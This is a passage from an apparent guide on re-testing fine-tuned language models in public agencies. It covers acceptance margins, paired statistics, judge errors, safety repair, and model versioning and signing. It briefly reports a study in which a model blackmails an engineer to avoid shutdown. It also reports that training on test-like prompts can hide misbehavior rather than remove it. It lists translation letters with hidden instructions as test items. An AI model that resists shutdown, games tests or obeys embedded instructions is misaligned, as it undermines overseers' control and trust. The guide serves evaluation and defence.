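The trivia test shows why an agency has to set its own limits. OR-Bench penalizes a model for declining harmless questions, but UNICC wanted its assistant to decline even those when the documents did not contain the answer. The factual errors were also specific to the job, and a publisher's benchmarks were unlikely to catch them. In one answer, the assistant said the World Bank had approved a $5.4 million grant for Madagascar, when the grant was for Comoros.

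The HarmBench figure of 2.2 percent is less reliable than the others because the official judge returned errors on 47.5 percent of the Apertus answers, which were too long for it. A second judge that could process all the answers gave a rate of 12.8 percent. The published rate for the model alone is 31.9 percent. The system may well be safer than the bare model, since UNICC had added its own filters, but comparing 2.2 percent with 31.9 percent doesn't show by how much.

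The evaluation is less independent than Dandapani and colleagues say, because UNICC runs the assistant and one co-author, Martin Jaggi, co-leads Apertus. But they published results that make both look bad and released the code so that others can check their work. Considerably less is public about Ticino's tool.

Another organization could also get around the confidentiality problem by running the released code on its own files, in its own data center, and sharing only the scores. The team used the code to generate many of its questions automatically from the World Bank documents, including 496 that sound relevant but that the documents cannot answer. The project did not have to prove that this works with secret material, because the World Bank documents came from a public website.

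A shared service looks like the best of the three arrangements for governments where several agencies fine-tune the same model. It could employ specialists that a single canton cannot afford, and the publisher could give it the manual review criteria that are too risky to publish. Each agency would still have to write the test for its own task and decide whether the results are good enough. But only one agency is known to run its own fine-tuned version of another public body's model, so a shared service would not have much work yet. For now, an agency like the one in Ticino will have to organize most of the testing itself.

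## How an agency re-tests its fine-tuned model

To measure what fine-tuning has changed, an agency gives the base model and its own derivative the same prompts and compares the answers pair by pair. No regulator prescribes a method, but research and the experience of a few public bodies support this order of work:

1. Set the acceptance limits before anyone sees a result.
2. Collect test prompts for the agency's task, general abilities, safety, over-refusal and every working language.
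3. Run both models on the same prompts with the same settings.
4. Repeat the runs, and if possible the training, with different random seeds.
5. Read the answers that changed.
6. Test the complete system, including its instructions, retrieval and filters.
7. Deploy the model, repair it or reject it.

A small office can do most of this with some technical help. Ruling out a worsening of one percentage point is harder, because it can take almost 3,000 prompts and the automated judges that grade the answers make too many mistakes for such a small margin.

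### Setting the limits

An agency needs an absolute limit, such as a minimum translation score, and a limit on how much worse the fine-tuned model may be than the base model. The second limit, which the agency sets before testing, is called a non-inferiority margin, a term from drug trials.

A fine-tuned model can beat its base model and still not be good enough for its task, as *HandsOnAid* (2026) illustrates. Its developers fine-tuned a model to give first-aid advice offline and tested it on 41 questions. When both models used retrieval, the fine-tuned model scored more than a point higher than the base model on a scale that goes up to 5. But its average was still only 2.51, which is poor for first aid.

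An absolute limit is not enough either. If an agency allows harmful answers to 2 percent of its test prompts, a model whose rate rises from 0.2 to 1.8 percent after fine-tuning still passes, even though it gives harmful answers nine times as often.

The agency should set both limits early, because people who have spent months on a model will find reasons to accept a loss once they see it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also describes a drift test that depends on bounds the tester chooses in advance. The official responsible for the tool should choose the margin, not the contractor that trained the model.

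For some failures, the agency should allow no margin. For example, if even one test answer contains a real asylum seeker's details from the training data, the agency should stop and find out why.

### Choosing the test prompts

The table shows what a test set could contain for a translation office like Ticino's.

| Part | Example prompts | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's task | Letters and statements that staff have already translated | Errors, omissions, softened wording |
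| General abilities | Summaries, simple questions, long documents if the tool will handle them | Loss of anything else that staff use |
| Safety | Requests for help with forging a permit; letters with hidden instructions | Harmful answers; obeying the letter instead of translating it |
| Over-refusal | Statements that describe torture or threats | Refusals and evasions |
| Languages | All of these in every translation direction | A loss in one language only |

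The re-test should include both harmful prompts and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, because a model could get a perfect score on either set alone by refusing everything or answering everything. The public test XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

Some of the safety prompts should have the same form as the agency's work, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest for models that have learned a narrow output format. For a translation tool, that means putting a harmful request inside a letter to be translated, as well as making the request directly.

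An agency needs more than one safety benchmark to re-test its fine-tuned model, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and then ran seven benchmarks on it. The model refused 79.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1 percent of those in AdvBench.

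The US Army built an early test suite for its own fine-tuned models. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how an Army research center trained open models on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. The team first compared versions by reading their replies to a fixed list of prompts. The replies suggested an improvement but could not show whether the models had lost general ability, so the team wrote a test suite called MilBench.

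MilBench has five Army tasks. Four have 10,000 items each and involve work such as choosing the missing word in a sentence or deciding whether one sentence follows another. The fifth has 577 questions from military academy and officer courses. Ruiz and Sell added two public benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and TruthfulQA for truthfulness, to detect losses in ability outside the Army's field. Their third model, TRACLM-v3, scored 69.9 percent on the officer questions and 61.3 percent on MMLU. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a general model of the same size, scored 60.8 and 52.0 percent on the same two tests.

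Those scores don't measure drift because the published comparison leaves out Mistral-7B-v0.1, the pretrained model the Army team started from. MilBench also has only multiple-choice questions, and none of the tasks that Ruiz and Sell list test refusals. Its software looks at the five most likely first tokens of the model's response and takes the most likely valid letter as its answer. This takes little compute, but it cannot show whether the model still writes a usable paragraph.

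Staff can open the results question by question, which is the most useful feature for other agencies. Ruiz and Sell point out that odd individual answers can reveal faults in the training data or the tokenizer that an average would hide.

### Keeping test data out of training

An agency can't trust a test score if the model has trained on the answers. This risk is easy to overlook when the training and test data come from the same archive. The Army team trained its models on doctrine and derived some of its test tasks from doctrine, so the training data may have included some of the test sentences.

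An agency should split its archive into training and test sets by case rather than by document, because two letters from the same case often share names and whole paragraphs. It should then search the training data for long passages that also occur in the test set, including translations of them. It should also exclude from the test set any document used to incorporate user feedback, such as the corrections Artificialy planned to incorporate from Ticino's staff.

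If the test prompts may have leaked into the fine-tuning data, the agency can write new, similar prompts. A fine-tuned model that beats the base model on the old prompts but not on the new ones has probably memorized answers.

### Testing in several languages

If an agency translates an English test set to cover other languages, the results may not be comparable. In February 2025, government AI safety institutes and partner offices presented a joint exercise on this problem. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages.

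*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran every language with the same software, a third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language checked them against a common guide. Australia and Japan also repeated the Chinese and Japanese tests on their own systems to see how much the computing environment affected the results.

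The two models gave acceptable answers 85.1 and 73.7 percent of the time on average. Other languages usually came within 10 to 15 percent of English. But English was not always the safest, and on privacy it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. An agency therefore can't treat a good English result as evidence about other languages, or assume that a bad English result is the worst case.

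Literal translation caused some of the difficulties. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The reviewers of the Cantonese answers worked under Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired, so the request was harmless. A Ticino office that borrows a test from Italy could have the same problem under Swiss law.

Models refusing in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which those cultures consider impolite. Software that counts refusals by searching for phrases like "I cannot" would miss many of these refusals.

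Reviewers working in the same language sometimes disagreed even with a common guide, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) called for clearer grading rules. It also found that agreeing on prompts and software from the start saved time compared with its previous exercise. Agencies that want to compare their fine-tuned models should also agree on prompts and software before testing.

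The results are only indicative because most languages had a single run and few reviewers. The exercise also compared languages rather than a model before and after fine-tuning, but the same difficulties arise when re-testing a model in several languages.

An agency should add prompts that mix languages, because letters from migrants often do. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists mixed-language prompts among those that can weaken safety training.

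### Running both models

Both models need the same prompts, standing instructions, temperature, answer length and software. Otherwise, the agency cannot tell whether fine-tuning or a setting caused a difference.

Before comparing its fine-tuned model with the base model, the agency should run the same test on the base model twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test. If 2 percent of prompts change from pass to fail between the two base-model runs, a similar share of changed results in the fine-tuned model is no evidence of drift.

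It is better to test a fine-tuned model at the temperature the agency's tool will use, and to collect several answers per prompt. A test at temperature 0 is easy to repeat because the model's answers hardly vary, but Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores can change with the temperature. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that chance variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than those a single answer per prompt would reveal.

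Asking a model the same question again, or paraphrasing or translating it, does not add an independent case. Five answers to each of 200 prompts still count as only 200 cases. Evaluators usually account for this by resampling whole questions, with all their variants and answers, when they calculate the margin of error.

The agency only has to test the checkpoint it deploys. But if it can also test a few models trained with other seeds, it will see how much the results might change the next time it retrains.

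### A worked comparison

Suppose that an agency runs both models on 1,000 safety prompts. The base model fails 20 and the derivative fails 35.

| | Derivative passes | Derivative fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model passes | 955 | 25 |
| Base model fails | 10 | 10 |

The 965 prompts on which both models pass or both fail contribute nothing to the difference. It comes from the 25 new failures, b, and the 10 repaired ones, c. With n prompts, the change in the failure rate is

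d = (b − c) / n = (25 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample of prompts to another, is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(35 − 0.225) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0059

The 95 percent confidence interval is

d ± 1.96 × SE = 0.015 ± 0.0116

which is about 0.3 to 2.7 points. Because the interval does not include zero, the derivative has very probably become worse. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass/fail results, agrees: if new and repaired failures were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

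In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing models question by question (pairing) instead of comparing their averages. If the agency had treated the two failure rates as separate samples, the interval would have run from 0.1 to 2.9 points. Pairing helps modestly here and helps more when the models fail on mostly the same prompts.

Now suppose the agency had set a margin of 1 point. The derivative passes only if the whole interval lies below 1. This interval reaches 2.7, so the derivative fails. The true worsening could still be less than 1 point, since the interval extends down to 0.3, but the agency has not shown that it is, as the test requires.

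1,000 prompts were too few. Even if the 35 changed results had canceled out almost exactly, the interval would have reached about 1.2 points. With that many changes, a derivative that was truly no worse than the base model would have had only about a 40 percent chance of passing.

The agency can work out the number of prompts it needs in advance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / m²

Here f is the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ and m is the margin. The 1.96 belongs to the 95 percent interval, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of passing a derivative whose true failure rate has not changed. If 3.5 percent of answers flip and the margin is 1 point:

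n = 7.84 × 0.035 / 0.01² ≈ 2,750

Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts, and doubling it would take a quarter as many. The agency can estimate f from a small pilot. It should not keep adding prompts until the model passes, because checking the result repeatedly makes a bad model more likely to pass by luck.

Free software can do these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a library that computes confidence intervals and runs statistical tests on the question-by-question results from common testing programs.

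### Rare failures and hidden losses

A clean result can also mislead. Suppose that a derivative answers 300 prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing none would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1 percent. An office that processes 20,000 documents a year could still have nearly 200 failures. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, the agency would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and they would have to resemble the documents it actually receives.

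An average across languages can hide a serious loss in one of them. Suppose an office tests five languages with 200 prompts each. The fine-tuned model fails on four fewer prompts than the shared model in each of four languages, but on 16 more in Ukrainian. The overall failure rate is unchanged, but the Ukrainian rate rises by 8 percentage points.

Setting a limit for each language solves this, but a small agency will then have to accept wider margins for single languages or collect far more prompts. With 500 prompts per language and the same 3.5 percent of flips, the smallest margin the agency could test with 80 percent power is about 2.3 points. If a sound model has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of five languages, it has only about a one in three chance of passing in all five.

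*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned version was worse on every safety measure and showed stronger demographic bias. An agency can check for demographic bias by changing only the nationality or sex of the person in a document and comparing the model's answers.

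Seth and colleagues found a similar problem in a model they trained on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only slightly, from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. On prompts about fair lending, however, the refusal rate fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent.

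The fair-lending figures look more precise than they are. All are multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance, while biased justifications rose from 16 to 23. The original model was already unfit for lending, so an agency should have used an absolute limit to reject it before fine-tuning.

### Reading the changed answers

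Grading thousands of long answers by hand for every new version is impractical, so most testers use another language model as a judge. The joint exercise found that the judge and human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 8.3 percent in French. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

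Even a good judge is too inaccurate for a margin of 1 point. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with clinicians on 88.8 percent of a sample of answers, which means it disagreed with them on about 11 in every 100.

A judge's errors would matter less if they affected both models equally, but fine-tuning changes how a model writes, which can change how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the base model's harmless answers and 3 percent of the derivative's. The derivative would then appear about 2 percentage points worse even if the two models were equally safe.

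Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models to harmful requests, made directly or through automated attacks, and compared four automated judges with those labels. The judges' accuracy depended on the model, the attack and the topic, and was often little better than chance, although the judges' developers had reported close agreement with people.

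This probably overstates the problem for an ordinary re-test. Schwinn and colleagues labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so their sample lacks easy cases such as plain refusals. But a judge that worked well on the base model still needs a new check on the fine-tuned one.

People should therefore read every answer pair where the judge's verdict changed. If 3.5 percent of verdicts change in a test of 2,750 prompts, that is about 96 pairs, perhaps a day or two of work. The readers should know the language and the subject but not which model wrote which answer. They should also read a random sample of the pairs where the verdict did not change, because a judge can repeatedly miss the same kind of failure. The agency then repeats the calculation with the corrected labels.

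If there are too many flagged answers to read, the agency can check a sample and adjust the reported failure rate. Schwinn and colleagues multiply that rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. With a reported rate of 3.5 percent and a precision of 80 percent, the corrected rate is 2.8 percent. This accounts for false alarms but not for failures that the judge missed.

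A second judge provides another check, though both judges can still miss the same errors. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes used two judges in their next exercise.

Reading the replies also shows what kind of failure has occurred, since a judge may flag meaningless replies as unsafe. To catch this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. High perplexity suggests that the derivative has started to produce nonsense. The agency then has to restore the model's ability to answer, because more safety training would not help.

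### Testing the complete system

A model that passes the test can still fail as part of a tool, so the agency has to repeat a smaller version with its own instructions, document search, filters and user interface in place. For a translation tool, the test inputs include scanned letters, very long files and text in the wrong language.

*HandsOnAid* separated the effects of fine-tuning and retrieval by testing the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same questions, each with and without retrieval. Fine-tuning alone raised the average score by 1.08 points, while adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model raised it by only 0.17. Medical professionals who rated ten questions per version found similar gains of 1.00 and 0.10.

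The developers also added a safety gate to the first-aid assistant. It changed the score by −0.02 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.09. The 41 questions may rarely have triggered the gate, so this result does not show that the gate is useless. An agency that relies on a filter should test it with prompts that ought to trigger it.

Testing the complete system does not replace testing the model, because a filter can hide a large drop in how often the model refuses harmful requests. The problem will reappear if someone later changes the filter or uses the model in another tool.

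### Deciding whether to repair the model

If the fine-tuned model meets every limit, the agency can deploy it. If it fails, the simplest fix is often to train again with a lower learning rate or with some examples of refusals in the training data. There are also dozens of methods for repairing a model, and Seth and colleagues built a software library, SafeTune, to compare them.

SafeTune first measures how much fine-tuning has weakened the model's safety. It averages refusal rates across seven benchmarks of harmful requests and measures over-refusal separately. In the SafeTune experiments, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and training data. Training on computer code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and by 64.5 points in another.

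The library then offers four kinds of repair:

- Patching changes the weights of the finished model by simple arithmetic. It takes seconds but needs matching reference models.
- Constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning with protection for refusals. It takes hours and needs the original training data.
- Unlearning trains the finished model away from harmful answers. It needs examples of what to forget and what to keep.
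- Steering alters the model's internal signals while it runs. It leaves the weights alone, so it works only as long as the extra software is in place.

The simplest patch, task arithmetic, uses the formula

new weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained weights − original weights)

The difference in brackets represents what safety training adds to the original model, and α sets how much of it to put back.

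The table shows average refusal rates for harmful requests, in percent, with one method from each of the first three groups.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Patching | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
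| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Patching was enough for the mild case, and the slower methods did better on the severe ones. Many of the repaired models refuse more requests than the original did, which could be an improvement or could mean that they now refuse harmless requests too. A translation office would need over-refusal rates before using any of these repairs, but the published comparison doesn't report them.

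Some repairs damage the model. One patching method, SCRUB, reduced the school math score to zero. In a medical case, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. Task arithmetic at full strength lowered it further, to 13.5 percent, and cut the medical exam score from 50.6 to 20.7 percent. At a lower strength (α = 0.2), it raised refusals to 72.0 percent and left the exam score at 50.0 percent. The best patch, SafeMerge, took 4.3 seconds and also raised refusals to 72.0 percent, which recovered only about half of the loss.

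The loan model shows why an agency must repeat the whole re-test after a repair. With patching and steering together, the model refused 97.5 percent of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning. But on the fair-lending test, which matters most to a lender, it still justified decisions by protected attributes in 83.3 percent of answers, compared with 66.7 percent originally.

SafeTune is useful for trying several repairs under the same conditions, but the evidence for its advice is narrow. Seth and colleagues trained every model in the main comparison with the same recipe (a single pass with an adapter) and one random seed. They did not test prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document) or long conversations.

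They also leave open whether the advice applies to a model with an unknown training history, such as one that a contractor delivers without training logs. An agency that receives such a model may not even know which original weights to use in the patching formula. The license could be another obstacle, since it allows free use for research and audits but not commercial use, so a contractor might have to pay.

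### Training on the failed prompts

If an agency adds failed prompts to the training data with correct answers, the model's score will probably improve, but its behavior may not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this with a test that places a model in fictional dilemmas, including one where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in a misbehavior test. The model's rate of misbehavior on the test fell from 22 to 15 percent, and to about 3 percent when the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without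 removing most of them.

A different dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the model gave them careful advice, worked better. Its 3 million tokens improved the model's test results as much as the largest set of test-like examples, which was about 28 times as large. The model trained on it also did better in a broader assessment.

These experiments concern Anthropic's own models and much more dramatic failures than a translation office would see. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training makes sense for narrow problems. If a tool keeps mistranslating one legal term, training it on corrected examples is the right remedy. But if it has started to help with forged documents, training it on the 20 prompts that revealed the problem may correct its answers to those prompts and little else.

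The agency should withhold part of its test set from whoever repairs the model and use that part only for the final decision. If the repaired model fails again, the agency will need new withheld prompts for the next attempt.

Rejecting the fine-tuned model may be a smaller loss than it seems, because the agency can go back to a model that the publisher has tested. On Artificialy's benchmark, Apertus 70B without fine-tuning came within two points of the fine-tuned 8B model, so an office with enough computing power to run the 70B model would lose little performance.

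## Recording versions and test results

A test result applies to one set of weights in one setup. An agency that fine-tunes a shared model therefore has to record which weights it tested, what software and instructions it used with them, and how it ran the test. Otherwise it can't know whether last year's result still applies to the tool its staff use today, or which version to go back to when a new one fails.

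Each available system covers part of this. Hugging Face identifies files exactly, but its field for the base model holds a name without a version. A digital signature shows that files have not changed since somebody signed them, and a bill of materials lists what went into a model, but neither shows how the model behaves. The US government's inventory of AI uses has no field for a base model. An agency has to combine information from these systems in its own record, which can fit on a page or two.

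### What identifies a deployed model

A hash of a model's files identifies the model reliably, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. A name such as "Apertus 8B" is not enough, since the publisher can upload new files under the same name.

Two tools with identical weights can still answer differently, so the agency has to identify the other parts too.

| Part | What to record | How a change can make an old result inapplicable |
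|---|---|---|
| Base model | Repository and exact commit | The publisher may have replaced the weights or tokenizer under the same name |
| Adapter or full weights | Hash of every file, including the configuration | Retraining produces a different model |
| Training data | Version and hash | New examples can shift behavior at the next training run, or contain questions from the test |
| Training settings | Learning rate, epochs, random seed, software | The same data can produce a safer or less safe model |
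| Chat template | Hash | The model receives the same question in a format it did not learn |
| Compression | Method and number of bits | Rounding the weights changes the calculation and can break it |
| System prompt | Full text and hash | Other instructions can change what the model refuses |
| Serving software | Versions, temperature, maximum answer length | The software may cut answers short or choose words differently |

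The chat template is the pattern of markers that separates the standing instructions, the user's text and the model's answer. An adapter's configuration usually contains its scaling factor, so someone could change how strongly the adapter acts without editing the file of trained weights.

The Canadian experiments with random seeds and the compression tests on Apertus 1.5 directly support two of the rows. The evidence for the rows on chat templates and system prompts is weaker, because it comes more from general knowledge of how language models work than from measurements of fine-tuned government models.

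Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) give an example involving serving software in *Every Eval Ever*. They reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared each answer's score with the official records of HELM, a widely used testing program. On one reasoning test, HELM's records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. In the new run, Pythia did answer, but scored poorly.

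An agency should also record the version of the test. Two teams reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 percent for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU because they used different testing software. In the HELM comparison, the same setup produced different questions for one benchmark because an update to the data software had changed the order of the rows. An agency should therefore store a hash of the questions as well as the benchmark's name.

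The test record should also include the formula behind each score. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard text if the tester divides the total error by the number of tokens, and 8.79 if by the number of words. An agency that uses perplexity to detect nonsense could mistake a change of formula for damage from fine-tuning.

Published results rarely include such details. Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 published results and found that 98 percent did not identify the service that ran the model.

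### How Hugging Face records lineage

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which saves each version of the files as a commit with its own hash. A branch name refers to the newest commit in a line of work, so it refers to different files after the next upload. A tag normally stays with one commit, but the repository's owner can move it. Rule *B615* in Bandit, a program that scans code for security problems, flags any download that doesn't specify a commit, including downloads by branch or tag.

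The Apertus team's (swiss-ai) sample code for Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509 breaks this rule because it loads the model by name alone. Anybody who copies the code gets whatever is on the main branch that day. The team also keeps intermediate checkpoints on other branches of the same repository, so the name covers many different models.

The uploader records a derivative's parent in a field called base_model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the field takes the parent's identifier, or several identifiers if the model is a merge. The identifier does not include a commit, so a reader can learn that an agency started from Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509, but not which version of the files the agency used, unless it adds the commit to the text of the card.

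| Entry | Who or what supplies it | What Hugging Face checks |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | Git, from the stored files | Nothing more to check, because the hash depends on the content |
| Base model | The uploader or the training software | No check of the weights |
| Type of derivative (fine-tune, adapter, merge, compressed) | Hugging Face infers it, or the uploader sets it | No check of the weights |
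| Training datasets and license | The uploader | No check that they are correct |
| Benchmark score | The uploader, or anyone who proposes a change to the repository | Only scores with a "verified" badge |

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the base-model field, which names a model's parent, is optional and that fewer than a third of public models include it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that some uploaders name the parent only in the model card's metadata and others only in the model's configuration file.

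Long chains are harder to follow because each model card normally names only the immediate parent, so one missing entry breaks the chain. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36 percent of model producers and 22 percent of users called missing links to parent models a barrier. About a third of producers and a quarter of users also complained about the lack of a standard file format for lineage.

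### Checking a declared parent

An agency can test a declared parent against the weights themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool that reads blocks of weights from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they line up. For the sampled weights x and y, one of its four measures is the cosine similarity:

Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

A value near 1 means the two sets of weights point in almost the same direction, which is very unlikely for models that two teams trained separately. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model and runs on a laptop.

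Bin Adil and Aamir tried it on 15 public models and eight possible parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in the other 107 pairings. The test was small, but it was fair because they took the true parents from the developers' documentation rather than from the base-model field.

The tool would help an agency that receives a model from a contractor without training logs. When a model matches two closely related parents about equally well, the tool reports a tie, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. Someone with access to the weights in Ticino could probably use the tool to confirm that they come from Apertus, after adding Apertus to the reference database if necessary. But the tool might not show whether Artificialy started from the pretrained version or the aligned one.

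### Test results on Hugging Face

In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which shows benchmark scores on a model's page and collects them in leaderboards. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes the submissions as "transparent, versioned, and reproducible". The first two terms are mostly fair, but whether anyone can reproduce a score depends on what the submitter chose to include.

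Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. Submitters may add the benchmark's version, the date, a link to the source and a short note. If they leave out the date, the page uses the upload date.

The listed fields do not include the model's version. A score is stored in the same repository as the weights, but an uploader can replace the weights in a later commit without updating the score. An agency that publishes a derivative should identify the tested commit in the note and link to a fuller record.

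The "verified" badge means that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with the testing program Inspect AI. This is good evidence that somebody ran the test, but that person may be the model's developer. The badge also doesn't show whether the benchmark suits an agency's work. The page for Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509 displays one score, 22.44 on open questions from a benchmark of law exams. The score has a link to a source but no "verified" badge.

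Other people can submit scores too, which could help outside testers who find a problem. But the model's author can remove a disputed score by closing the submission, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard. By default, Hugging Face shows only base models on leaderboards, so most fine-tuned derivatives don't appear unless the maintainers change the setting.

Every Eval Ever, a project by Batzner and colleagues, fills much of the gap. It provides a standard file format for recording who ran a test, which model they used, how they ran it, what the score means and, optionally, each answer. It marks missing details as missing instead of assuming default values. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so corrections appear as separate entries.

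A converter can now send Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face with a link back to the full record. It supports four benchmarks so far, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. All four test knowledge or reasoning, so a migration office could not use the converter for its results on refusals or translation. The office could still use the file format internally.

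### Internal registries

An agency that works with confidential files will probably keep its model in an internal registry. MLflow, a widely used open-source program, numbers each version of a registered model and can link a version to the training run that produced it, including the settings and scores that staff logged. Staff can also attach a label such as "production" to one version and later move the label to another.

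The registry makes it much easier to find and restore an old version, but it is limited as evidence because it contains only what the agency's own staff or contractor entered. If they never logged the base model's commit or the system prompt, an auditor won't find them there. An auditor should also ask for the version number behind a label, since "production" may have referred to a different model on the day of a disputed decision.

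### Digital signatures

A signature helps when the agency, the contractor and the data center exchange files. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, runs a project for signing models of any size and format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard behind the project. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the standard to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalog.

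The signing software computes a hash of every file and signs the list of file names and hashes. As *model-signing 1.1.1* explains, the recipient's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If somebody has swapped the adapter on the way to the data center, the comparison fails.

To establish who signed a model, an agency can use its own key or Sigstore, a free signing service. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a Sigstore setup in which the training system gets a certificate that is tied to the identity of a developer or computer system and is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a log that nobody can edit without being detected, which helps expose an insider who signs an unauthorized model. An office that doesn't want outsiders to see when it updates a sensitive tool may prefer its own key.

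A valid signature shows that a known signer approved exactly these files. It doesn't show whether the model is good, which data went into it, or whether anyone tested it, since a contractor can also sign an untested adapter.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its parent model, datasets, licenses and software. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, which programmers already used for ordinary software. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, distinguishes the bill from a signature, which protects the files, and from build provenance, which records how they were made. A careful agency would want the bill, the signature and the build provenance.

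The bill shows what its author declared. Sharif points out in an Internet-Draft (a proposal, not an adopted standard) that both formats document lineage without verifying it cryptographically. An agency can sign the bill, but the signature only shows who made the claim. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions AIBoMGen, one of the newer tools, which writes and signs the bill during training, when the software can record the datasets and hashes directly.

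Erfan and colleagues' study shows how little a valid bill can contain. They used a standard tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and every bill received the first 20 points for basic fields such as the format's version and the bill's serial number.

The information an agency needs for re-testing was much rarer. About 39 percent of the bills listed datasets, and about 25 percent listed training settings. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any substance. These bills were generated automatically from public pages, so a team that writes one during training could do far better. But an agency shouldn't accept a contractor's bill just because a program has checked its format.

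### A complete record

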